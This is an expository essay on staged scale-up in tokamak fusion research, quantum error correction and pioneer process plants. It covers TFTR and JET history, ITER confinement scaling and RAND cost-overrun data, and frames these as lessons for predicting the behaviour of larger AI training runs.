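# Staged scale-up with heavy instrumentation: lessons from fusion and quantum computing for scaling AI

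## Why larger systems surprise their builders, and what staged scale-up does about it

Staged scale-up is a way of developing a technology when nobody can yet predict with confidence how it will behave at full size. Engineers build a small system, measure it closely, use the measurements to predict what a larger one will do, and build the larger one only if the results justify it. Fusion researchers and builders of quantum computers both work this way because both have found faults in large machines that were absent or unnoticed in small ones. AI developers also scale up in steps, training new models with more computation than earlier ones, and they also want to predict what the next model will do before they train it.

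Tokamaks are an early example. These ring-shaped machines use magnetic fields to hold a gas so hot that its atomic nuclei fuse. The first tokamaks heated the gas by running an electric current through it, and denser gas held its heat for longer, which was promising. Around 1980, laboratories added external heaters with more than ten times the heating power of the current. The harder they heated the gas, the faster it lost heat. At a conference in Aachen in 1984, Robert Goldston of Princeton presented a statistical analysis of several machines, which showed that the time the gas held its heat fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power. Physicists came to call this the "Goldston catastrophe". In *The history of research into improved confinement regimes*, Wagner (2017) judges that an attractive reactor would hardly have been possible on that trend. In 1985, the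 first runs with beam heating on Princeton's new and much larger Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) "confirmed fears", according to Bell (2014) in *Achieving 10MW Fusion Power in TFTR*.

### Tokamaks, qubits and trained models

The hot gas in a tokamak is a plasma, in which electrons have come loose from their atoms. A reactor would burn two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, whose nuclei fuse to produce a neutron and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle. The neutron flies out of the plasma, while the alpha particle, which carries about a fifth of the energy released, stays inside and heats the plasma around it.

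Two numbers measure the machine's performance. The energy confinement time is the plasma's stored energy divided by the power it loses, so a plasma that stores 10 megajoules and loses 10 megawatts has a confinement time of one second. *Progress Toward a Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (Cordey, Goldston and Parker, 1992) estimates that a reactor needs about three seconds. The fusion gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that the operators put in. The plasma breaks even at Q = 1. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has a target Q of 10, with a design output of 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (ITER, *60 years of progress*).

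Q depends mainly on the product of density, temperature and confinement time, and arithmetic on that product explains the word "catastrophe". Density times temperature is a measure of stored energy, and in a steady plasma the stored energy equals the heating power times the confinement time. If operators quadruple the heating and the confinement time halves, the stored energy only doubles. The plasma is hotter, but the product of stored energy and confinement time is unchanged. TFTR did worse than this in its ordinary operating state. *Results from Deuterium-Tritium Tokamak Confinement Experiments* (Hawryluk, 1997) reports that its confinement time was inversely proportional to heating power raised to the 0.7, which means that a fourfold increase in heating cuts the product by more than 40%. Physicists recovered much of the loss through better-insulated states of the plasma, one of which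 Wagner's group in Garching had already found in 1982.

A quantum computer works with qubits. A qubit gives 0 or 1 when read, like an ordinary bit, but between readings it can hold a combination of the two. Quantum algorithms use these combinations to speed up some calculations in chemistry and cryptography. Heat, radiation or an imperfect control signal can spoil the combination, and the error rate is the chance that this happens in one operation or one cycle of the machine. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that the best machines with many qubits had only recently reached about one error per thousand operations on pairs of qubits, while many applications need less than one in ten billion.

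To close the gap, engineers spread one unit of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and continually check these against each other to find and correct errors. If the physical qubits err too often, adding more of them introduces more errors than the checks remove, and the logical qubit becomes less reliable. Below a threshold error rate, the logical qubit becomes more reliable as it grows, in theory exponentially. The theory also assumes that errors are roughly independent.

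The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text (a token) across a huge collection of writing, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions, calculated as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

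In post-training, developers shape the model's skills and conduct, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Loss, like confinement time, is a single number for a whole system. Because it is an average, it may hardly change when a model gains or loses a skill that matters in only a few passages per million.

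### Three kinds of scale-dependent surprise

A scale-dependent surprise is a fault or behaviour that appears in a larger system but was absent or unnoticed in a smaller one. It helps to sort these surprises by how much warning the smaller system gives.

Sometimes builders know about an effect but misjudge how fast it grows. This is mostly what happened with the tokamaks of the early 1980s. Physicists knew that turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, but results from Princeton in 1978 had suggested that it would do less harm than they had feared. According to Wagner, they had underrated how sharply turbulence increases once the temperature drops too steeply from the centre of the plasma to its edge. A similar concern today is bursts in which the edge of the plasma suddenly gives way and throws heat at the wall. *The Negative Triangularity Tokamak Path for Fusion Pilot Plants* (2026) describes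 these bursts as generally inconsequential in today's experiments, but with projected damage that "scales severely with reactor size".

Leakage, where a qubit slips out of its two working states into a third, is a measured example of a problem that matters more in larger quantum systems. Google Quantum AI and collaborators ran logical qubits with and without a routine that clears leaked qubits. The routine made little difference to a logical qubit built from 17 physical qubits, but substantially helped one built from 49. With the routine, the factor by which errors fell from the smaller size to the larger was 35% higher. A team that tested only the smaller size would have had some reason to leave the routine out.

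A threshold that small systems never reach is harder to deal with, because those systems may show no sign of it. A reactor plasma must be heated mainly by its own alpha particles. These carry a fifth of the fusion power, so they supply more heat than the external systems only when Q, the ratio of fusion power to external heating power, exceeds 5. *Review of D-T Experiments Relevant to Burning Plasma Issues* (Hawryluk, 2001) gives a Q of 0.64 for the Joint European Torus (JET) and 0.27 for TFTR. The alpha particles in JET therefore supplied about 13% as much heat as the operators did, whereas in ITER at its target Q of 10 they would supply twice as much. Physicists cannot learn how a mostly self-heated plasma behaves from a machine in which they provide nearly all the heat.

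They could still learn part of it. The same review notes that alpha heating per unit of volume at the centre of the best JET and TFTR plasmas was comparable to what ITER should have, so the experiments could test whether alpha particles trigger certain instabilities. But the ratio of alpha heating to total heating was still too low. A smaller machine may be past one threshold and far short of another, so its builders have to know which quantity sets each.

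Finally, rare events become frequent when a machine has more parts or runs for longer. If each part has a certain fault about once in a thousand days, a ten-part machine has one about every hundred days and a thousand-part machine has one about every day. Longer runs also make rare faults more likely to appear, as radiation in quantum processors has shown. In *Resolving catastrophic error bursts from cosmic rays in large arrays*, McEwen, Faoro and colleagues (2021) set 26 qubits of a Google processor to 1 and read them all every 100 microseconds, in a hundred one-minute recordings. About once every ten seconds, many qubits failed together. In one event, the number of simultaneous errors rose from about 4 to about 24 and took tens of milliseconds to settle. The team traced the bursts to cosmic rays and natural radioactivity.

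The strikes came independently of each other, so the chance of at least one in a run of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is one in ten thousand for a millisecond test and 99.8% for a one-minute run, and the calculations for which people want error-corrected machines may take hours. The bursts also violate error correction's assumption that errors are independent. Google's engineers redesigned the qubits to suppress them. The 2024 experiments then ran for 20 billion cycles, about five and a half hours, and detected six bursts of a different kind, roughly one an hour. Bursts of this general sort already limit the best error-correction experiments, according to *Qubit error bursts in superconducting quantum processors of Quantum Inspire* (Di Carlo, Samiotis and Kamlapure, 2026). It seems fair to expect more rare errors like these, because they remain after engineers remove the common ones.

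### The five tasks

Staged scale-up consists of five tasks: choosing the step, predicting the result, instrumenting the system, scaling it up in phases, and deciding at a pause point how to proceed. One campaign on TFTR included all five. In 1993 the machine's operators switched from pure deuterium to the deuterium-tritium mixture that a reactor would burn.

Choosing the step means deciding which quantities to increase and by what factor. If the step is small, measurements on the old system are still a guide to the new one, but scaling up takes more machines and more years. Zohm (2019), in *On the size of tokamak fusion power plants*, argues that a programme should demonstrate the largest leaps in intermediate machines before it extrapolates to a power plant. This is nearly the only remedy for thresholds, because careful work below a threshold can't replace crossing it in an affordable machine.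 The tritium campaign mainly changed the fuel, in a machine that its operators had run for almost ten years. If nobody chooses the step deliberately, several quantities may jump at once, making it very hard to tell which one caused a fault.

A numerical prediction written down beforehand turns the result into a test. The TFTR physicists calculated from their deuterium experiments that adding tritium to the fuel would multiply the fusion power about 162 times, and that with 30 megawatts of heating they had an even chance of reaching 7 megawatts. By the second day of full tritium operation, they had produced 6.2 megawatts with just under 30 megawatts of heating. If they had got 2 or 20 megawatts, they would have known that something in the physics had changed along with the fuel. Without a prediction to compare against, it is easy to miss an effect that grows faster than it should.

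Instruments have to show the cause of a failure as well as detect it. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that error-correction data recorded Google's hourly bursts but gave little insight into their cause. Earlier monitoring had followed only the qubits' loss of energy. The team built a measurement that also followed their frequency, on 60 qubits every five microseconds, and found that radiation strikes were lowering the frequencies for about a millisecond at a time. Without such a diagnostic, engineers can see a problem but must guess at the repair. TFTR's staff likewise installed new alpha-particle detectors before the tritium arrived, but they could set up and calibrate some of these only with the neutrons and alpha particles from real tritium reactions.

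This is one reason to raise a finished machine to full power in phases. Starting on 12 November 1993, the TFTR team ran 71 shots over ten days with only about 2% tritium in the gas, to check the fuel system and calibrate the detectors. Full tritium operation began on 9 December. The operators increased the number of tritium beams gradually, from one to four on the first day and to seven on the second, with deuterium shots in between for comparison. A fault usually does less harm at low power than at full power. Spending more time in each phase also makes rare events more likely to appear before power is raised again. When the team tried for 10 megawatts in May 1994, one shot reached 9.3 and ended in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma, from which the machine took several days to recover.

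A pause point is a planned stop where the team must meet named conditions, called restart conditions, before starting the next step. Without pause points, the other four tasks can still produce excellent records, but nobody has to act on them. In June 1993 the US Department of Energy held a formal review of TFTR's readiness for tritium, followed by a review of the review. In September, after three safety-related incidents, the laboratory made a second, unplanned stop of almost a week to examine itself. It resumed operation in October under closer scrutiny.

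Other decisions were looser. On the second day of full tritium operation, the physicists followed their written plan and passed their goal of 5 megawatts. Bell recalls a serious discussion in the control room about whether to stop there. They continued and reached 6.2 megawatts. At the time they were under threat of closure and had promised their sponsor 10 megawatts.

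## Choosing the size of the next step: tokamaks from the 1970s to ITER

TFTR's operators raised its power in small stages, but the machine was one of the largest steps in the history of fusion research. Physicists planning it in 1974 wanted it to produce up to ten million watts of fusion power, when existing tokamaks produced about a tenth of a watt. The table below compares TFTR with the machines that came before and after it. The major radius is the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma, and the current is in millions of amperes (MA).

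| Machine | Major radius (m) | Plasma current (MA) | Heating power (MW) | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, Princeton (1974) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 W |
| PLT, Princeton (from 1975) | 1.3 | under 1 | a few | negligible |
| ASDEX, Garching (from 1980) | 1.65 | under 1 | a few | negligible |
| TFTR, Princeton (1994) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 40 | 10.7 MW |
| JET, Culham (1997) | 3.0 | 4.2 | 25 | 16.1 MW |
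| ITER, France (design) | 6.2 | 15 | 50 | 500 MW |

The rows for TFTR and JET describe their record shots with deuterium and tritium. ATC (the Adiabatic Toroidal Compressor), PLT (the Princeton Large Torus) and ASDEX ran without tritium. The machines grew far less in size than in output. TFTR's radius was nearly three times ATC's, and ITER's is about twice JET's.

### From a tenth of a watt to ten megawatts

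The Princeton physicist Dale Meade, in *TFTR Twenty Year Perspective*, compares ATC's performance in 1974 with what TFTR had to achieve. The current had to rise tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 MA, and the heating power more than a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 30 MW. The plasma had to be ten times hotter and last a thousand times longer. The product of density, temperature and confinement time had to increase by a factor of 1,000, and fusion power by a factor of 100 million.

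Already well-known nuclear physics accounts for most of that last factor. Deuterium nuclei fuse roughly 8,000 times as fast at 120 million degrees as at 12 million. Replacing half the deuterium with tritium multiplies the fusion power by about 200 at the same temperature. Keilhacker (1999), in *Fusion Physics Progress on JET*, reports that matched pairs of shots later confirmed the expected factor of 210. TFTR's plasma also had about 35 times the volume of the plasmas of 1974. Together, these factors give an increase of 8,000 × 200 × 35, or 56 million, at the same density. The physicists could trust this arithmetic, but they could not calculate whether 30 megawatts of heating would bring the plasma to 120 million degrees, because that depended on how well a large, strongly heated plasma would hold its heat.

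They limited this risk through their choice of goal. In July 1973 Robert Hirsch, who ran the fusion programme at the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for a tokamak at Oak Ridge that would burn deuterium and tritium. Bell recounts that Harold Furth of Princeton offered a cheaper idea in December, saying, "If all you want is neutrons, here is how to do it". Furth proposed to fire beams of fast atoms into the plasma, where some would fuse on impact even if the plasma itself was too poorly insulated to burn. This required a product of density and confinement time about thirty times lower than a reactor needs. In July 1974 Hirsch approved the Princeton plan, TFTR, which was the more modest of the two proposals even though it called for a hundred-millionfold increase in fusion power. Its target was 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy per pulse, which determined the current, field and beam power.

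### Approval before the evidence

Funding for large tokamaks came before the evidence that should have guided their design. The 1973 oil embargo made energy research urgent, and Meade (2009) reports in *50 Years of Fusion Research* that the US fusion budget grew fifteenfold in ten years. Construction began on TFTR in 1976, JET in 1977, Japan's JT-60 in 1978 and the Soviet T-15 in 1979. Meade calls these very large steps "taken before all the R&D was completed". In ITER's *Taking the Big Leap*, Richard Hawryluk, then a young researcher at Princeton, recalls that optimism was great and nobody knew how many problems remained. He considers the extrapolation to these machines arguably greater than the one ITER now faces.

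Laboratories had built mid-sized tokamaks such as PLT to learn how confinement changes with size, current and heating, but the main answers came too late for TFTR's designers. They had estimated its performance using a theory of turbulence in which one instability was expected to grow much worse as the plasma got hotter. In 1978 PLT reached nearly 70 million degrees without the expected harm. At about the same time, results from Alcator A, a smaller machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted an optimistic formula. Researchers discovered only in 1981 that strong heating reduced confinement, and they found a partial remedy on ASDEX in 1982. A planner who had waited until 1979 for more evidence would have been more confident in the design but still wrong. Getting the right answer would have meant waiting until the year TFTR first ran.

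The early commitment was risky. After the first experiments with beam heating, TFTR's projected fusion power fell below 1 megawatt, less than the bottom of its target range. An unplanned discovery rescued the machine. In May and June 1986 James Strachan's group cleaned hydrogen out of the limiter, the graphite surface that the edge of the plasma touches. With the same current, magnetic field and beam power as before, the product of density, temperature and confinement time rose 28-fold. Princeton called these plasmas "supershots". They needed days of preparation, and a single violent disruption could spoil the limiter's condition. The whole TFTR programme cost $1.65 billion, by Meade's account, or 22% of US fusion spending from 1975 to 1997, and without the supershots much of that money would have gone to a machine that could not do its main job.

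The programmes gained time by not waiting, and probably got machines that would not have been funded later. American physicists proposed four successors between 1980 and 1990, and the government built none of them. It cancelled one because the cost estimate had reached $1.7 billion. Another was already in the 1989 budget when the Department of Energy withdrew it because nobody could guarantee that its plasma would ignite, that is, keep itself hot without outside heating. If TFTR's sponsors had waited until 1982, they would have asked for money when it was harder to get. Having the large machines already built also let physicists try new ideas at large size. In 1986 the JET team reproduced the H-mode, a better-insulated plasma discovered on the smaller ASDEX four years earlier.

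### What TFTR and JET found

TFTR's three official objectives were to study the physics of large tokamaks, gain experience with engineering at reactor scale, and produce 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy. Its best pulse produced 7.6 megajoules. Its peak fusion power of 10.7 megawatts required about 40 megawatts of heating, so TFTR fell well short of the break-even that Princeton had led the public to expect. From November 1993 to April 1997, the operators ran about 1,090 shots with tritium and opened or serviced the tritium system more than a thousand times without contaminating anyone. About 35% of the tritium they injected stayed in the vessel, mostly in layers of carbon deposited on the walls. JET's 1997 campaign gave a similar result, and ITER's designers then decided against using carbon walls during tritium operation.

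The alpha particles behaved much as theory had predicted, but one possible effect was hard to detect. Theorists had warned in the 1980s that alpha particles could set off magnetic waves in the plasma, and that the waves could throw the particles out before they had heated it. Bell reports no increase in such waves during the first two days of full tritium operation. In 1996 the team found them by looking just after the heating beams switched off. While the beams were on, their fast particles had damped the waves. Rimini reports in *40 years of JET operations* that JET's physicists used the same method in 2021 and saw the waves on several instruments.

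JET's founders wanted to study how plasma interacts with the wall, how to heat it, how it behaves as conditions approach those of a reactor, and what alpha particles do. In the first two years of strong heating, from 1984 to 1986, confinement fell as heating power rose, just as it did on smaller machines. The H-mode then roughly doubled confinement. At high current, JET held its heat for about a second even under strong heating. Because of this result, the designers of JET's planned European successor raised that machine's current to 20 MA, and the ITER design of the 1990s called for 21 to 24 MA. ITER's partners later settled on the smaller machine in the table.

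Impurities became JET's main obstacle. In November 1991 the team made the first high-power shots with tritium in any tokamak, using about 10% tritium in the fuel, and reached 1.7 megawatts. Within two seconds instabilities had overheated the wall tiles, and carbon poured into the plasma, diluting the fuel. Rebut, then JET's director, wrote in *Magnetic Confinement Fusion* in 1992 that such dilution was a major threat to a reactor. The laboratory rebuilt the bottom of the vessel with a separate chamber called a divertor. Magnetic fields steer the outermost plasma into it so that pumps can remove material that comes off the wall. The laboratory tried three versions, each more closed than the last. The second lowered the gas pressure around the plasma, as expected, but left the plasma no cleaner.

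The 1997 campaign produced the 16.1 megawatts in the table. Keilhacker puts the ratio of fusion power to heating at 0.62, close to the 0.64 in Hawryluk's review. In a separate experiment, the team varied the proportion of tritium from zero to more than 90% while holding the external heating constant. The centre of the plasma was hottest at the mixture that produced the most alpha particles. At that mixture, about 1.3 megawatts of alpha heating raised the electron temperature by about 15 million degrees. This was good evidence that alpha particles heat a plasma about as well as theory predicts.

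Jean Jacquinot, then one of JET's deputy directors, later told ITER that the team made the 16-megawatt shot mainly to beat TFTR. In his view, the useful result was a set of steadier shots that gave 4 megawatts for five seconds, because physicists could extrapolate from those to ITER. Later campaigns pursued this kind of sustained output. JET's best pulse released 22 megajoules of fusion energy in 1997, 59 in 2021, and 69 in 2023, the year JET closed. By then JET had a metal wall like the one planned for ITER, so the results came from conditions closer to ITER's.

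JET also exceeded its maximum design current of 4.8 MA. The operators reached that current in 1985 and, after upgrades to the power supplies, reached 7.1 MA, nearly 50% more. The extra current mattered because confinement improves almost in proportion to current, and it let JET do part of what might otherwise have needed another machine.

An accident in JET's first year or so could have removed that margin. The operators lost vertical control of a plasma at fairly modest current, and it pushed on the vessel with a force of about 250 tonnes. Seismometers about ten miles away registered it. Engineers calculated that the same failure at 4.8 MA would produce more than 800 tonnes and might damage the vessel beyond repair, so they improved the control system and fitted stronger supports before going further. Disruptions were a danger to JET, although, as Rimini notes, people who run small and medium-sized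 tokamaks do not always regard them as a problem. The available theories had not always predicted the forces well.

### Several designs at once

The four large tokamaks differed on purpose, because each project made a different judgment about which features would matter. TFTR combined very strong heating with a plasma of round cross-section, the shape physicists understood best. JET had a D-shaped plasma, JT-60 had a divertor from the start, and T-15 had superconducting magnets.

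The H-mode suited JET's D-shaped plasma much better than TFTR's round one. It worked best when the magnetic field lines crossed near the edge of the plasma, at an X-point, so that the plasma's boundary did not rest on a solid surface. JET's designers had chosen the D shape to allow a stronger magnetic field and to study taller plasmas. They had not planned for an X-point, but the tall vessel and adaptable coils had room for one, and later for the divertor. TFTR instead got its results from supershots, which ITER will not use as its standard way of running. If governments had paid only for TFTR, nobody would have known by the late 1980s whether the H-mode worked in a large machine. Funding only JET would have meant no long tritium campaign in the 1990s, because JET was busy with its divertor.

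Staff and data moved between the projects, which made the comparison more useful. Paul Thomas joined JET in 1980, went to Princeton the next year to learn to operate a tokamak, and spent nine months with the JT-60 team in 1988.

Building a second design protects only against mistakes in the choices on which the designs differ, such as plasma shape or magnets. It gives little protection against a mistake in the physics they share. Confinement worsened in TFTR, JET and JT-60 when operators increased the heating, because turbulence affects round and D-shaped plasmas alike. Carbon walls also retained tritium in both machines that used it as fuel.

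### Large steps and small ones

The argument for large steps is that some physics appears only above a threshold, which small steps can take decades to reach. No machine with a Q well below 5 will have a plasma that mostly heats itself, however many a programme builds. If each new machine raised Q by a quarter, twelve in a row would only get from JET's 0.62 to about 9, still short of ITER's target of 10. At six years of construction each, they would take 72 years.

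The strength of this argument depends on how abruptly plasma behavior changes on the way to a burning plasma. Meade lists the important effects and finds that most grow continuously as self-heating increases. He names one exception, the waves triggered by alpha particles, which start when the alpha pressure gradient reaches a threshold. TFTR crossed that threshold locally, under special conditions, at a Q of about 0.3 or less. Physicists can therefore detect many of these effects early on a smaller machine, provided they know what to look for and can create the right conditions.

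Small steps make it easier to find the cause of a result and quicker to change course. In 1969 British physicists took a laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed that the T-3 tokamak was as hot as the Soviets claimed. Princeton converted its main machine, which was of a different type, into a tokamak in six months and soon reproduced the result. By contrast, adding a divertor to the much larger JET required a shutdown from 1992 to 1994. Physicists also identified the confinement problem on smaller machines. In 1981 they varied the heating power while holding other conditions constant, and saw its effect on confinement directly. So much changed at once between ATC and TFTR that a poor result on TFTR alone would have been much harder to interpret.

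Europe tried to have both, through a strategy that Rebut describes as a sequence of major machines supported by medium-sized, specialised ones. The H-mode shows how this can work. Researchers discovered it on a medium-sized tokamak, then used a large one to test whether it carried over. The strategy requires the smaller machines to keep running while the large one is being built, which is also when they compete with it for funding.

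A further question is how many new things to try in one machine. Rebut, Watkins and colleagues (1991), in *A program toward a fusion reactor*, argued against putting everything into a single next step. A reactor needs long burning plasmas, superconducting magnets, a way to breed tritium and materials that withstand neutrons, and these would mature at different times. A machine that combined them all would carry an unacceptable risk of failure. They proposed three facilities instead:

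- a very large tokamak with a radius of 8 metres and a current of 30 MA, but with conventional copper magnets, to show sustained burning;
- a smaller superconducting tokamak, running mostly without tritium, to try out new ideas;
- a neutron source for testing materials.

They estimated the cost at 7 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over ten years, when the world was spending about 1.2 billion a year on fusion. Their largest machine would have been bigger than ITER but would have needed less new technology. The proposal separates how far to increase a quantity from how much untried equipment to depend on, two decisions that the phrase "step size" tends to merge. The partners chose the single machine, so the plan was never tested. Its schedule, with a demonstration reactor running in about 2015, looks very optimistic now.

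The strongest objection to very large steps is that people retire between them. JET first ran in June 1983, and more than four decades later no substantially larger tokamak has operated. Knowledge can also be lost when a machine is dismantled. According to Rimini, Princeton did not take every chance to learn from TFTR's used components when it dismantled the machine, and JET's closure is now the main opportunity to do so. JET's last two tritium campaigns give a rough idea of how much continuity helps. The 2021 campaign was JET's first full deuterium-tritium campaign in 24 years. The 2023 campaign was shorter but delivered more pulses for the scientific programme, because the team had recent experience and had improved its procedures.

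Some physicists have argued that stronger magnets could avoid the dilemma. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the plasma pressure, and the pressure a tokamak can hold rises with the square of its magnetic field. Doubling the field therefore allows up to 16 times the power from the same volume. Bell shows that the ceiling on TFTR's fusion rate followed the fourth power of the field, which gives the argument some support. TFTR's 10.7-megawatt shot used a field of 5.6 tesla, about 10% above the original rating, which by this rule raises the ceiling by about 45%.

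The Compact Ignition Tokamak, which the Department of Energy withdrew in 1989, applied this idea. Its planners expected it to produce 400 megawatts for five seconds at a cost of $0.7 billion. Meade, who later led the design of a similar machine called FIRE, calculates from more recent confinement data that it would have reached a Q of 35. He was not neutral, and nobody can now check the figure by experiment. But the episode shows a problem with requiring certainty before a step, since the machine was meant to find out whether a plasma would ignite. In 2002, FIRE was estimated to cost $1.2 billion and ITER $5 billion. The cheaper design would have left the problems of continuous operation for later, because copper magnets at such fields overheat within seconds or tens of seconds. Several private companies now hope to remove that limit with new superconductors.

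### Evidence from 44 process plants

Fusion has produced too few large machines for a statistical test of step size. The chemical, oil and minerals industries have built many more plants, some with new technology. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) is a RAND study of these plants for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know why cost estimates for synthetic-fuel plants kept rising. The researchers persuaded 34 companies to supply confidential records on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, with about 400 items of information on each.

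For costs, they took 106 estimates made at various stages of 40 projects and divided each by what the plant finally cost. They first removed the effects of inflation, changes in planned capacity, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, and those made when engineering was nearly complete averaged 93%. The external causes that companies tended to blame accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

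Most of the remaining variation was associated with five features that planners could have known early: the share of the investment in technology unproven in commercial use, trouble with impurities during development, the number of linked process steps, the completeness of the estimate, and how well the company had defined the project and its site. Together they explained 83% of the variation. Each additional 10% of investment in unproven technology lowered the ratio of estimated to actual cost by about three percentage points.

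For a project that uses no unproven technology and is average in other respects, the published equation predicts that the estimate will cover about 90% of the final cost, so the plant will cost 12% more than estimated. If half the investment is in unproven technology, the estimate covers 75% and the overrun is 34%. If the process is also still in research and development when the company makes the estimate, the estimate covers 66% and the overrun is 52%. A company that demonstrates its process before committing to a full plant therefore gets a much more reliable forecast, at least within this sample.

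New technology also hurt production. Of 43 plants with usable records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design output in the second half-year after start-up, and nearly a quarter produced less than half of it. The number of new process steps had a correlation of −0.67 with output, compared with −0.33 for the share of cost in new technology. Several new steps in one plant therefore seem to reduce output more than a single expensive one. This fits Rebut and colleagues' argument for separate machines. It is weaker evidence about growth in size alone, because RAND counted large scale-ups as only one of several kinds of unproven technology.

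Merrow and colleagues found no link between pilot plants and later success, in either cost or performance, which is awkward for anyone who recommends intermediate steps. They warn that missing data hampered this part of the analysis. The result may also be misleading because companies paid for a pilot plant only when they could not get the design information in some other way, so the projects with pilots were probably riskier to begin with. If pilots had brought those projects up to the average, the data would show no link, just as they would if pilots had done nothing.

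The sample is also limited because companies volunteered and had the final say on which plants to include, and with 400 items on 44 plants, some patterns could easily appear by chance. The 1981 report advises firms to refit the equation to their own projects before relying on it. It also notes that a pioneer plant can overrun its budget, perform badly and still repay its owner if the plants that follow it work well. RAND later widened the question to very large projects in general with *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), which examined 52 civilian projects costing from $500 million to more than $10 billion. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 1981 results.

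## Predicting the next step in numbers: plasma confinement and quantum errors

The RAND researchers could measure how far process plants fell short because companies had written down beforehand what each plant should cost and produce. Scientists need a similar record before they switch on a larger machine, or nobody can tell afterwards which results were surprises. Each prediction needs a range, because without one the scientists can excuse any miss. It also needs to state the conditions under which they expect it to hold.

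Tokamak physicists and builders of quantum computers both predict how their next machine will perform by fitting a simple curve to results from existing machines and extending it. AI developers do the same with pretraining loss. The method takes little effort and often works, but the data used to fit a curve cannot show where the curve will stop being accurate.

### A confinement time for ITER

The standard formula for ITER dates from 1998. Physicists call it IPB98(y,2), after a collection of studies called the ITER Physics Basis. It applies to H-mode plasmas with regular bursts at the edge, which is how ITER should normally run, and it gives the energy confinement time τ in seconds:

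τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58 × M^0.19

The table defines the terms and works out ITER's case, using the design values listed by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues in *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*. (ITPA is the International Tokamak Physics Activity, which maintains the data.)

| Quantity | ITER value | Exponent | Resulting factor |
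|---|---|---|---|
| I, plasma current (MA) | 15 | 0.93 | 12.4 |
| B, magnetic field (tesla) | 5.3 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| n, electron density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | 10.3 | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| P, heat lost across the plasma's edge (MW) | 87 | −0.69 | 0.0459 |
| R, major radius (m) | 6.2 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| κ, elongation (roughly the plasma's height over its width) | 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| ε, minor radius divided by major radius | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.516 |
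| M, average mass of the fuel nuclei (hydrogen = 1) | 2.5 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column together, and then by 0.0562, gives a confinement time of 3.62 seconds. Doubling the radius would nearly quadruple that time, and doubling the lost power would cut it by 38%. The exponent for lost power is almost the same size as TFTR's 0.7 in its ordinary state, so extra heating shortens confinement by about the same proportion in the H-mode.

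Physicists got these numbers by fitting measurements, not from a theory of turbulence. They took logarithms of the measurements, which turns a product of powers into a sum, and found the exponents that fitted best. They had 1,310 measurements from nine tokamaks, which Verdoolaege and Hall (2023) list in *H-Mode Confinement in Tokamaks with Fully Metallic Walls*. ASDEX supplied 431 of them, DIII-D 270 and JET 246. The rest came from ASDEX Upgrade, PDX, PBX-M, JFT-2M, Alcator C-Mod and JT-60U, with only nine from JT-60U. JET and JT-60U, the two largest machines, therefore account for less than a fifth of the data. ITER's radius is twice JET's. The longest confinement time in the international database is 1.2 seconds, according to *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023), and ITER's predicted time is three times that.

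The same paper finds that the formula misses measured confinement times by 22% on average in one subset of the database. For ITER, *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* quotes a standard deviation of 14% and a 95% interval of ±28%. These ranges look narrow for a machine so far outside the data, but they make the prediction testable. A confinement time of 3 seconds in ITER would be consistent with the formula, while 2 seconds would mean that confinement no longer followed it.

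Fairly small errors in predicting confinement can greatly change the heating power a fusion reactor needs. Confinement time scales as heating power to the −0.69, so stored energy grows only as power to the 0.31. In the simple model that Zohm uses for power plants, the heating needed to sustain a given plasma therefore scales as confinement quality to the −3.23. If confinement were 14% worse than predicted, making up the shortfall by heating alone would take about 63% more power.

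ITER's operators could instead leave the external heating at 50 megawatts and accept a cooler plasma. Fusion power varies roughly as the square of the stored energy, and a fifth of that power returns to the plasma as alpha heating, so a loss of confinement also reduces the heating and cools the plasma further. On these assumptions, with everything else unchanged, confinement one standard deviation (14%) below the prediction would lower Q from 10 to about 6, and confinement one standard deviation above it would raise Q to about 16.

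### What newer data have done to the formula

Most of the original measurements came from machines with carbon walls. JET and ASDEX Upgrade later switched to metal walls, which are closer to what a reactor needs, and by 2020 they had added nearly 1,700 measurements to the database. Their operators had to inject a lot of gas to keep heavy metal impurities from building up in the plasma, and this affected confinement. When Verdoolaege and colleagues first refitted the formula, their estimates of ITER's confinement time mostly fell between 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. One subset of the data, restricted to the plasmas closest to ITER's planned conditions, still gave 3.5 seconds.

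The final version, ITPA20, predicts 3.07 seconds with an uncertainty of 0.46 seconds, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Confinement scaling with machine size*. A variant that uses only machines shaped roughly like ITER gives 2.90 seconds. These values correspond to a Q of 5 or 6 by the rough calculation above.

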